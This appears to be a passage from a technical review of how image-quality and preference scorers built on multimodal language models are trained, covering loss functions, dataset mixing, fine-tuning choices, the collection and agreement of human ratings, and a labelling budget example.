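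Q-Align puts the border between "fair" and "good" at 3.4, so an image rated 3.4 is labelled "fair" and one rated 3.41 is labelled "good". In DeQA-Score, the same change in rating changes the probability of each level by at most half a percentage point. On KonIQ, the typical error from converting a rating into a label fell from 0.374 points with Q-Align's method to 0.018 with DeQA-Score's.

The loss for the level token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label $p$ and the model's prediction $\hat p$:

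$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}.$$

For the image above, three predictions would have these losses:

| Prediction | Loss with the single label "fair" | Loss with the spread label |
|---|---|---|
| 96% "fair", 1% for each other level | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| The same spread as the label | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| The mirror image of the label, leaning towards "poor" | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The single label favours the overconfident model and scores the other two equally. The spread label punishes both overconfidence and leaning the wrong way. Information about the distance between levels comes from the spread labels, which give neighbouring levels similar shares, rather than from the formula.

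For comparison, You and colleagues retrained Q-Align on the same base model. With KonIQ as the only training data, the spread labels raised PLCC on KonIQ from 0.941 to 0.953, but SRCC only from 0.940 to 0.941. On LIVE Challenge, whose photographs were not in the training data, PLCC rose from 0.853 to 0.892 and SRCC from 0.860 to 0.879. In a separate test that changed only the labels, PLCC rose on all eight test sets and SRCC on six. The spread labels therefore mainly improve the spacing of the scores, and improve their order less.

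It also makes the model's uncertainty informative. The retrained Q-Align tended to put nearly all its probability on one level, and averaging over levels recovers little in that case. DeQA-Score's predicted distributions were much closer to the raters' own. The bell curve is still an assumption, as Tang and colleagues point out, and it fits badly when the raters split into two camps.

DeQA-Score also provides evidence on whether the level words' meanings help with unfamiliar images. When the five words were reversed, SRCC fell by only 0.010 on KonIQ but by 0.087 on LIVE Challenge. When they were replaced with "car", "bus", "train", "plane" and "ship", it fell by 0.004 on KonIQ and 0.009 on LIVE Challenge. Misleading words therefore do harm outside the training collection, but unrelated words work nearly as well as the right ones.

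### Regression on the number

A scorer with a small network as its readout can train directly on the rating. For a predicted score $\hat y$ and a mean opinion score $y$, the two common losses are the squared error $(\hat y-y)^2$, which Q-Scorer uses, and the absolute error $|\hat y-y|$. Squared error gives more weight to large errors. If three predictions are off by 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, the third makes up 98% of the total squared error but 83% of the total absolute error. If a model cannot tell apart three images rated 2.0, 4.0 and 4.2, the single score that minimizes squared error is the mean, 3.4, while the one that minimizes absolute error is the median, 4.0.

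A large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its input, so Tang and colleagues argue that regression has no conversion error in principle. Training on a few thousand noisy ratings may still not find the right function. In practice, regression and spread labels perform similarly. When trained on KonIQ, Q-Scorer, which uses regression, had an SRCC of 0.948 on KonIQ and 0.870 on LIVE Challenge, compared with 0.941 and 0.879 for DeQA-Score, which uses spread labels.

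A model can also be trained on rating levels first and numeric scores second. In *LMM4LMM*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score generated images separately for visual quality and for match with the prompt. The first stage trains the model to rate images with Q-Align's five words and to answer yes-or-no questions about them. The second trains a regression network to predict the ratings from the model's last hidden state, with absolute error as the loss. The idea is that a language model handles words like "good" more easily than numbers like 61.5, so training on words first gives the regression a better starting point.

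The first stage helped somewhat. Without it, the SRCC fell from 0.886 to 0.865 for visual quality and from 0.897 to 0.888 for the match with the prompt. On the generated images of AGIQA-3K, which the model had not been trained on, the difference almost disappeared (0.799 and 0.801). The model apparently learns most of what it would have learned from the words during five passes through tens of thousands of rated images.

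### Preference pairs

A preference pair has no correct score for either image. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring image $w$ to image $l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}.$$

The loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. Suppose a scorer gives 2 to the city flooded with ice cream and 1 to the glossy cone above the dry street, which implies a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the flooded city. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the flooded city and 1.31 if the annotator chose the cone.

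| Lead of the chosen image | Predicted chance of the choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, $1-P$, which determines how strongly training pushes the chosen image's score up and the other image's score down. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no influence, and pairs it ranks wrongly have the most. This is efficient if the labels are right, but if an annotator clicked on the wrong image, that error changes the scores more than any correct label does.

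PickScore and HPSv2 express their losses as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Ma and colleagues show that this reduces to the formula above when there is a clear choice between two images.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score changes nothing, because

$$(r_w + c) - (r_l + c) = r_w - r_l.$$

Each additional point multiplies the odds that an image is preferred by $e$, about 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. Ma and colleagues report that HPSv3 gives the generator Kolors an average of 11.79 on prompts for characters and 9.87 on prompts for designs. This doesn't show that Kolors is better at characters than designs, because no training pair compared a character with a design from another prompt.

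### A mean and a spread for each image

HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter multimodal LLM. The model processes the image and its prompt, and a small network on top turns the resulting features into two numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$. Instead of one fixed score, each image thus has a bell curve of possible scores. The predicted chance of a preference is the Bradley–Terry formula averaged over both curves:

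$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal N(r_1\mid\mu_1,s_1^2)\,\mathcal N(r_2\mid\mu_2,s_2^2)\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

The loss is again $-\ln P$ for the recorded choice. Suppose image 1 leads by three points, and both images have the same spread:

| Spread of each image | Predicted chance that people prefer image 1 | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
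| 1 | 91% | 0.10 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.69 |

With a spread of 2, the loss on a label that contradicts the model falls from 3.05 to 1.69, but the loss on a label that agrees with it rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The wider spread therefore lowers the average loss when more than about 10% of the labels for such pairs contradict the model. So training rewards the model for widening the spread on images people disagree about and keeping it narrow elsewhere.

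Reducing the lead from 3 to 1.5 points would make the prediction for a single pair less confident by the same amount. But each image can appear in several pairs, and lowering its mean score would change the predictions for all of them, including pairs on which people agree. The spread gives the model a second way to account for contradictory labels. HPSv3 learns the spread only from people's choices, while DeQA-Score learns it from the measured spread of the ratings.

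The spreads don't affect which of two images HPSv3 ranks higher, because the image with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of being preferred. Any improvement in pairwise accuracy must therefore come from better means. Ma and colleagues tested this by changing the loss and the base model separately. The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent on four test sets, including HPDv2, which belongs to HPSv2, and HPDv3, which belongs to HPSv3.

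| Base model | Loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | not stated | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | mean and spread | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | plain Bradley–Terry | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | mean and spread | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Adding the spread raised accuracy on the four sets by 0.7, 2.2, 0.1 and 0.6 points. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 2.88%, which does not match its table. Going from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 4.6 to 10.6 points. Even with the new loss, the smaller multimodal LLM did worse than CLIP on three of the four sets, so the base model accounts for far more of HPSv3's accuracy than the loss does.

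The largest gain from the spread was on Pick-a-Pic, where each label is one user's choice. Ma and colleagues kept only the HPDv3 training pairs on which annotators agreed with high confidence, which leaves fewer doubtful labels to soften. This pattern fits the purpose of the loss, but each version was trained only once, so differences below a point could be chance.

### Ties and separate dimensions

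Two images can be equally good for different reasons. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended HPSv3's method to image editing, where a generator changes an existing picture according to an instruction. Experts rated each edited picture from 1 to 4 for how well it followed the instruction, and again for visual quality. EditReward predicts a mean and a spread for each dimension, averages the two means, and uses the result in HPSv3's formula.

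Suppose the instruction is to replace a red car with a blue bicycle. Edit A gets 4 for following the instruction and 2 for quality, because the bicycle casts no shadow. Edit B gets 3 for each. Both edits total 6, so they tie. Many training sets would exclude this pair, but EditReward includes it twice, once with A as the winner for following the instruction better and once with B as the winner for higher quality.

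If the model scores either edit one point higher than the other, the plain Bradley–Terry loss for the two copies totals 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.62. With equal scores the total is 1.39, the lowest possible. The duplicated pair therefore teaches the model to score the two edits equally, or to give them wide spreads. Wu and colleagues hope that it also teaches the trade-off between the dimensions, but the loss, as they define it, uses the combined score and doesn't include which edit won on which dimension.

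Their test of the method can't settle the question, because they also increased the training data from 130,000 to 200,000 pairs. Accuracy on GenAI-Bench, a public set of human choices between edits, rose from 62.2% to 64.0%, while the result on EditReward's own benchmark fell from 37.8% to 36.8%.

The choice of loss made a much larger difference. EditReward scored 49.6% on GenAI-Bench when trained with squared error on the sum of the two ratings, and 64.0% when trained with the pairwise loss. Guessing gets 25.9%. A single expert rated each picture in the training data on a coarse scale, so regression has to fit how strict that expert was. If the same expert rated both pictures in a pair, the strictness cancels out. The pairwise loss should have less of an advantage when each rating is an average over many people, as in KonIQ.

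Separate small networks for the two dimensions scored 3.8 points higher than a shared one. That gain is hard to interpret because adding the two means instead of averaging them lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, even though the sum is just twice the average and a model could compensate by halving its scores. The advantage of separate networks may also come from the scale of the scores or from chance variation in one training run.

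### Combining several datasets

Developers want to train on as many ratings as possible, but a 4 in one study can mean something different from a 4 in another because raters adjust to the pictures in front of them. Suppose a slightly blurred photograph would get 2.5 in a collection of sharp holiday pictures and 4.0 in a collection of badly damaged ones. A regression model trained on both kinds of labels for similar photographs will predict about 3.25, which is off by about 0.75 in either collection. Rescaling every dataset to run from 1 to 5 doesn't solve this. You et al. show pictures from several datasets that have nearly the same rescaled score but obviously different quality.

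Comparisons within a dataset avoid the problem. DeQA-Score draws two images A and B from the same dataset and uses their ratings to calculate the chance that a rater would find A better:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

With means of 3.4 and 2.7 and standard deviations of 0.7, $p$ is 0.76. If the raters in one study were half a point stricter, both means would fall by 0.5 and $p$ would stay the same. If they used only half of the scale, the difference between the means and the standard deviations would both halve, and $p$ would again stay the same.

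The model's own means and spreads give a predicted chance $\hat p$ by the same formula, and the fidelity loss compares the two:

$$L = 1-\sqrt{p\,\hat p}-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-\hat p)}.$$

For $p = 0.76$, the loss is 0 if the model predicts 0.76, about 0.04 if it predicts 0.5, and 0.15 if it predicts 0.24. The loss never exceeds 1, so one bad label does limited damage. DeQA-Score adds this loss to its level-token loss, which still uses each dataset's absolute ratings.

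Q-Align simply mixed the datasets. It converts each dataset's ratings into the five words, using that dataset's own range, and trains on all the images together. By the argument above this should fail, but it worked fairly well. You and colleagues trained both scorers on growing mixtures, with these SRCCs:

| Training data | Scorer | KonIQ | KADID-10k | PIPAL | LIVE Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
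| KonIQ and SPAQ | Q-Align | 0.940 | 0.708 | 0.411 | 0.879 |
| | DeQA-Score | 0.943 | 0.719 | 0.474 | 0.888 |
| the same plus KADID-10k | Q-Align | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.420 | 0.883 |
| | DeQA-Score | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.496 | 0.887 |
| the same plus PIPAL | Q-Align | 0.932 | 0.954 | 0.671 | 0.845 |
| | DeQA-Score | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.690 | 0.857 |

Adding KADID-10k's artificially distorted images to the training data hardly hurt Q-Align's performance on photographs. One likely reason is that five broad rating levels hide small differences between the datasets' scales. Another is that a model can often recognize which kind of collection an image comes from and learn a separate standard for each.

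Training on PIPAL, which contains the output of image-processing algorithms, caused more problems. Q-Align lost accuracy on KonIQ, while DeQA-Score did not. On LIVE Challenge, which neither had trained on, both lost at least 0.03. The fidelity loss can reconcile the scales of the training sets, but it can't make training on an unusual kind of damage useful for scoring ordinary photographs. The same loss also helped Q-Scorer, raising its SRCC on KonIQ from 0.939 to 0.951 when Tang and colleagues trained it on KonIQ, SPAQ and KADID-10k.

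Preference pairs need no such correction, because each pair comes from one study. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on 1.5 million pairs from four sources, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward. The mixture reached 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test, while the same model trained only on Pick-a-Pic's data reached 70.6%. On ImageReward's test, the figures were 66.8% and 65.5%. But pooling pairs removes only differences of scale, so if one group of annotators prefers vivid colours and another prefers natural ones, training will still produce a compromise.

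### Which weights change

The loss determines the direction of each training step, but developers choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Q-Scorer uses, add the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while adapters of rank 8 train $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4% as many. Training only the small network on top, as in the LAION aesthetic predictor, takes the least compute.

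| Scorer | Weights trained | Learning rate | Images or pairs per step | Passes through the data | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | all | 0.000002 | 384 | 2 | 48 |
| EditReward | all | 0.000002 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| DeQA-Score | all | 0.00002 | 64 | 3 | 8 |
| Q-Scorer | adapters and the scoring network | 0.00002 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| LMM4LMM | connector first, then rank-8 adapters and the scoring network | 0.00001 | 8 | 1, then 5 | 1 |

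The learning rate sets the size of each step. Training on KonIQ took DeQA-Score about an hour and a half on eight GPUs and Q-Scorer about half an hour on two.

You et al. tested which parts of the model need training. The connector passes the image encoder's output to the language model. The figures are SRCCs after training on KonIQ, SPAQ and KADID-10k.

| Image encoder | Connector | Language model | KonIQ | LIVE Challenge | AGIQA-3K |
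|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | frozen | adapters | 0.797 | 0.695 | 0.750 |
| frozen | frozen | all weights | 0.867 | 0.747 | 0.711 |
| frozen | trained | adapters | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.672 |
| trained | trained | adapters | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.756 |
| trained | trained | all weights | 0.944 | 0.887 | 0.745 |

When the encoder and connector were also trained, using adapters in the language model worked about as well as fully fine-tuning it. With the encoder frozen, the model did much worse on photographs, even when the language model was fully trained. A plausible explanation is that the original encoder discards some of the information about blur and noise that photo ratings depend on, so the language model can't use it. But on the generated images of AGIQA-3K, the version with the least training scored 0.750, slightly above the fully trained one, so what the encoder learned from rated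 photographs helped little with generated images.

LMM4LMM provides the closest test of training only the small network. Without adapters, and with only the connector trained beforehand, its SRCC for visual quality was 0.828, compared with 0.886 for the full method. Increasing the base model from 8 billion to 26 billion parameters raised the score without adapters only to 0.834. For a fixed budget, these results favour adapting a smaller model over putting a new scoring network on a large frozen one. Adapters also leave the original weights intact and may preserve more of the base model's other abilities.

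## What human judgements are needed, and how many?

Training a scorer costs much less than collecting human ratings. Q-Align took nine minutes to train on KonIQ using four A100 graphics chips, which Wu and colleagues estimate would cost less than two dollars in cloud computing. At five seconds per rating and a wage of $3 an hour, collecting KonIQ's 1.2 million ratings would cost about $5,000. Developers therefore save far more money by collecting fewer ratings than by training faster.

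### Ratings, comparisons and votes

*Rating scales.* *KonVid-150k* (Götz-Hahn, Hosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rating study in unusual detail, although it used short videos rather than images. Crowd workers read instructions, looked at examples of each quality level and took a quiz. They then graded five-second videos from bad to excellent. The researchers hid test questions among these, using videos that were either excellent or badly damaged, and discarded all ratings from anyone who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right. They set the pay at $3 an hour and allowed eight seconds per video, so a rating cost two-thirds of a cent. These questions catch people who click at random, but not people who are careless about the difference between "fair" and "good". A few workers got around the controls by disabling JavaScript and submitting pages without rating anything.

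*UHD-IQA Benchmark Database* (2024) uses consistency to assess raters. Raters see some images twice, and if someone gives similar ratings both times, their ratings are probably less noisy.

Even careful raters disagree. A common model of their disagreement makes the variance of single ratings depend on the average rating $x$:

$$s^2 = a\,(-x^2+6x-5).$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, this is largest at 3 and zero at both ends, because the average can be 1 or 5 only if everyone agrees. According to Götz-Hahn and colleagues, $a$ should lie between 0.11 and 0.21 for video quality, which gives a standard deviation between 0.66 and 0.92 points in the middle of the scale.

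Averaging removes much of this noise, and the first few ratings help the most. In a pilot study with 600 videos, Götz-Hahn and colleagues collected two separate sets of 50 ratings per video. The SRCC between the two sets' averages was 0.9. With only five ratings per video from one set, it was still 0.8.

*Paid comparisons.* A choice between two images cancels out differences in strictness between raters. It takes about as long as a rating. Ma and colleagues describe two example pairs, for which the average times were 5.7 and 9.6 seconds. But a choice carries less information than a grade on a five-point scale, and it doesn't show how much better the chosen image is. Some raters rush here too. The fastest answers on those two pairs took 0.9 and 1.3 seconds, hardly enough time to read a prompt.

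Judgements can come from users of a public image service, who choose between images because they want one. These users are unpaid, and they know what they meant by the prompt. The operator still has to generate at least two images per vote and run a service that people want to use. It can't train the voters, and it usually gets only one vote per pair, so it can't measure how often people would agree.

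| Data | Task | Judgements per item | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KonVid-150k | grade one video | 5 | quiz and hidden test questions |
| HPDv3, newly rated pairs | choose one of two images | 9 to 19 | entry test and agreement filter |
| HPDv3, Midjourney images | choose one of four images | 1 | none |
| Arena | choose one of two images | 1 | removal of careless voters |

### HPDv3: many raters per pair

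HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, contains 1.17 million pairs drawn from 1.08 million images. The images include the output of 16 generators and 57,759 photographs that Ma and colleagues selected for their high quality.

To find suitable raters, Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs. The artists' agreement was 80%. All other raters had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Someone who guessed would pass 0.6% of the time. But if a typical artist sides with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would pass only 63% of the time, so the test selects people for their taste as well as their care.

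Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair. The guidelines warned them not to rate images only by how well they matched the prompt. Only pairs with a confidence above 95% went into training. Ma and colleagues give no formula for this confidence, but it is not simply the share of votes. One example pair has 8 votes out of 9, or 89%, and a confidence of 0.98. A coin-toss test would give this value, since at least 8 of 9 fair tosses land on a particular side with a probability of $10/512 \approx 0.02$. Another pair has about 95% of 19 votes and a confidence of 0.95, which looks like a plain share of votes.

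This procedure takes a lot of work. It produced 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs used to train HPSv3. Even if only nine people rated each pair, that makes 5.9 million judgements, which would take about 11,400 hours at seven seconds each. Rating the pairs that failed the filter took additional time.

The other 870,000 pairs had different controls. Ma and colleagues took pairs from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, and 250,000 from the older HPDv2. They trained a filtering model on a small, hand-picked set of good examples and used it to choose which HPDv2 pairs to consider. A model much like HPSv3 therefore selected about one in six of the training pairs.

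Another 150,000 pairs came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator they accessed through the chat service Discord. Midjourney produced four images for each prompt, and the user picked one. Each pick yields up to three pairs, with the chosen image as the winner, but doesn't show how the user would rank the other three. These users took no entry test, and nobody else judged their images. Some may have picked an image because it suited a project, even if another looked better. However, their picks compare images from the same generator, whereas the paid raters mostly compared images from different generators, or a generated image with a photograph.

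### What agreement implies for accuracy

Ma and colleagues report an average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, where ten people judged each pair. They don't define the measure exactly. It is most likely the chance that two raters choose the same image, which would be 50% if they chose at random. It can't be the average share of votes for the winning image, because ten people choosing at random would average 62.3%, which is higher than the HPDv2 figure.

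On that reading, the figures limit how well any scorer can predict a single person's choice. Suppose a share $q$ of all possible raters, at least half, prefers one image in a pair. Two random raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. The best possible scorer always favours the more popular image, and so matches a random rater with probability $q$. If $A$ is the average agreement over many pairs, the best possible accuracy lies in this range:

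$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit applies if people agree completely about some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the upper limit applies if every pair is equally contested. The range is 60% to 72% for HPDv2 and 76% to 86% for HPDv3.

HPSv3 nevertheless scored 85.4% on HPDv2's test, which is possible because the test labels combine several people's votes and are therefore easier to predict than one person's choice. The table below shows how often a majority vote picks the image that most people would prefer. The last column shows how often a pair would pass a filter that requires at least eight of nine raters to agree. That threshold is my reading of the first confidence example.

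| People who prefer the more popular image | Label right, 1 rater | Label right, 9 raters | Label right, 19 raters | Pair passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 81% | 7% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 97% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 99.8% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% | 77% |

The filter removes most wrong labels, but it also removes most close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 split of opinion corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points and a 95:5 split to a lead of 2.9. A scorer trained almost entirely on pairs with splits like 95:5 gets little training signal about how small the lead should be when opinion is more evenly divided. This matters for picking the best of 16 images from one generator, because many of the candidates are similar. The unfiltered Midjourney and Pick-a-Pic choices probably compensate for some of this.

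Dropping contested pairs from a test also raises every scorer's accuracy without improving any scorer. Similarly, better raters and easier pairs could both have contributed to the difference between 76.5% and 59.9%. HPDv3 added excellent photographs and newer generators to the older material, and people agree more easily when one image is much better than the other.

HPSv3 is 76.9% accurate on HPDv3's own test, which is almost the same as the average agreement, but it may still have room to improve. With at least nine votes behind each label, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 76.5% to nearly 100%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

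### Arena: one vote per pair

Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. That is close to the minimum of 5.9 million judgements behind HPDv3's newly rated training pairs. Unlike Ma and colleagues, who had the same pairs judged repeatedly, Arena collected votes on new prompts and new images.

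Single votes are noisy, but a model can still learn from them if the noise is random. If 70% of voters prefer one kind of image to another, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%, even though each pair has only one vote. Consistent errors do more harm, for example if many people click on the brighter image without reading the prompt. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training, but they don't give the criteria for either filter.

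They also altered every training image slightly. They changed brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted the hue a little, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, or just over one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. This was meant to stop the scorer from relying on differences in colour or texture too small for people to notice. Ban and colleagues don't report a version without these changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

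The base model, Qwen3.6-27B, is trained on each vote only once. A second pass could make it memorize individual votes, including the careless ones.

To test the effect of data size, Ban and colleagues saved the reward model at four points during training and used each version to train the same image generator. Each step of reward model training used 1,032 pairs. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the trained generators with the original on 1,000 prompts.

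| Votes seen | Training steps | Wins against the original generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | about 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | about 480 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | about 5,400 | 64.2% |

More votes helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 100,000 to 5.6 million added 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 61.7% to 66.6%, and each version was trained only once, so the small difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes isn't meaningful by itself. The first row also understates what 10,000 votes can do, because that version took only ten training steps, whereas a team with 10,000 votes would train on them several times.

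### How few labels are enough?

Wu and colleagues trained one version of Q-Align on 20% of KonIQ's photographs and another on the full training set, which is 70% of them. The figures are SRCCs, and the last row gives the best result on each test set among six earlier methods, all trained on the full set.

| | KonIQ | LIVE Challenge | AGIQA-3K | KADID-10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align, 20% | 0.903 | 0.840 | 0.740 | 0.607 |
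| Q-Align, 70% | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| Best earlier method, 70% | 0.929 | 0.870 | 0.708 | 0.662 |

Trained on 2,000 KonIQ photographs, Q-Align came close to the earlier methods on other photographs and beat them on generated images. It lost the most on KADID-10k's artificial distortions. For aesthetics, training on 26,000 photographs, or 10% of the AVA collection, gave an SRCC of 0.776. The best earlier method needed 236,000 photographs to match that, and Q-Align reached 0.822 with all 236,000. Each KonIQ photograph has about 120 ratings, though, so the 2,000 photographs represent about 240,000 judgements.

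Adding more comparisons can also stop helping early. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) tested two models that predict people's ratings of image captions, one trained on up to 12,485 ratings and the other on up to 62,425 comparisons generated from the same ratings. The comparison model did best with about 7,500 comparisons, reaching an SRCC of 0.881. The rating model reached 0.884 with the same number of labels and peaked at 0.888. The extra comparisons drew on the same pool of images and captions, whereas each Arena vote adds its own prompt and two images. This may be why more Arena data kept helping into the millions of votes.

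Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that the content of the pairs matters more than their number. They trained HPSv3's model separately on HPDv2's data and on ImageReward's, which has about a sixth as many comparisons. Both versions scored 64.4% on the Pick-a-Pic test. On the HPDv3 test, the HPDv2 version scored 66.6% and the ImageReward version scored 63.4%. The model trained on the full mixture, which included pairs of the same kind as the test, scored 76.9%.

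A small number of ratings can help even without fine-tuning. *Measurement-Aware Multimodal LLM for No-Reference Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that giving a 27-billion-parameter model 80 rated examples, without fine-tuning it, raised its overall result on medical scans from 2.18 to 2.48. This is a little over half of the way to the best fine-tuned version's 2.73. But a simple method with no language model, trained on measurements of the scans, reached 2.61.

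### Labels from models and markets

A base model can also produce labels itself. In *Decoupling Perception and Calibration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a multimodal LLM with 8 billion parameters, not trained for this task, to grade images with Q-Align's five words and to choose the better image in random pairs. They trained a small vision network on these answers, giving more weight to choices the large model was sure of, and then fine-tuned the network on a limited number of human ratings. The table gives the small network's SRCCs. AIGIQA-20K, like AGIQA-3K, contains generated images.

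| Share of human ratings used | AGIQA-3K | AIGIQA-20K | KonIQ | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.749 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.861 |
| 10% | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.921 |

AGIQA-3K has about 3,000 images, so 10% of its human ratings covers at most 300 images. Using that 10% without the model's labels gave 0.759. The model's labels alone also reached about 0.75, and the two together reached 0.84.

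Li and colleagues argue that multimodal LLMs already perceive quality well and only need to learn each dataset's scale. The results support the first claim better than the second. The large model's scores had an SRCC of 0.816 on AGIQA-3K without any training. But rescaling scores doesn't change their order, so the small network's rise in SRCC from 0.749 to 0.841 must mean that the human ratings also corrected its ranking.

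*LLaVA-Assessor* (2026) describes a larger version of the same idea, mainly for video. Experts labelled a first dataset, which was used to train a model. That model then did the main labelling of a second dataset, and other models and people checked the labels. Most of the final training data is machine-made, and the final model performs well on several benchmarks.

Labelling with a model is risky because its mistakes are consistent. Random errors by human raters tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but a model that scores glossy images too highly will do so throughout the dataset. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found signs of this problem when scorers labelled preference pairs for training a generator that fills in missing parts of pictures. With HPSv2 as the labeller, more data raised the results on four automatic scorers, including HPSv2 itself, but the study concludes that the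 generator exploited HPSv2's flaws and that this undermined the training. A team that uses model-written labels therefore needs human judgements for its test set.

Sales prices are another source of labels that requires no raters. In *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the prices of 1,596 art prints with rankings by three people who didn't know the prices. Only 24.2% of the pairs had different prices, and most of the raters preferred the more expensive print in only 34.7% of those, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The prints appeared in order of price, cheapest first, so a habit of favouring the first images may have lowered the figure. The raters also agreed with one another on only 62% to 68% of pairs. In any case, prices depend on the artist's reputation and on demand, so they are a poor substitute for asking people.

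### A budget for 5,000 images and ten raters

Suppose a team has 5,000 unrated images and ten raters, and each rater has time for 500 ratings. At eight seconds per rating, that is a little over an hour of work for each rater. The team could collect one rating for every image, five ratings for 1,000 images, or ten ratings for 500.

Assume that single ratings vary around an image's true average with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.8$, in line with the formula for raters' disagreement, and that the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.65 across images. These values also reproduce the fall from 0.9 to 0.8 that Götz-Hahn and colleagues saw when they cut the number of ratings from 50 to five.

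Linear regression gives a rough idea of how well a scorer would learn from each plan. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the part of the true score that the model can't predict even with unlimited data, say 0.3. With $N$ images, $n$ ratings per image and $k$ weights to learn, the extra squared error from having limited data is about

$$\frac{k}{N}\left(u^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right) = \frac{k}{Nn}\left(n\,u^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

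The total number of ratings, $Nn$, is the same in all three plans, so the error grows with $n$.

| Plan | Typical error of a label | Correlation of labels with true averages | Extra error of the scorer, relative to the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 images, 1 rating each | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 images, 5 ratings each | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 500 images, 10 ratings each | 0.25 | 0.93 | 2.1 |

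The first plan produces the best scorer despite having the worst labels, because the model learns more from a rating of a new image than from another rating of an old one. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear regression, but a study of translation found a similar advantage. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating $n$ documents once ranked translation systems more consistently than rating $n/2$ documents twice.

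More ratings per image are worth collecting when images are expensive. If obtaining an image costs $c$ times as much as rating it once, the formula is lowest at $n = (\sigma/u)\sqrt{c}$ ratings per image. With the values above, that is between two and three ratings if the two costs are equal, and eight if an image costs nine times as much as a rating.

Test images need more ratings than training images. Even a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only 0.63 with single ratings, so the team couldn't tell whether a low correlation was due to the scorer or the labels. With ten ratings per image, the limit rises to 0.93. All ten raters should therefore grade 200 test images, and each of the other 4,800 images should get one rating. That makes 6,800 ratings, or about an hour and a half of work per rater. With 200 test images, a measured correlation of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02,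 so the team could detect a large improvement but not a small one.

The team should assign the training images to raters at random, 480 to each. Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings then removes most of the difference between strict and lenient raters. By the same regression formula, the 4,800 single ratings are about as informative as 590 images with perfectly known scores. That is not many, so the team could first train on labels from a large multimodal LLM, as Li and colleagues did, and use the human ratings to correct those labels.

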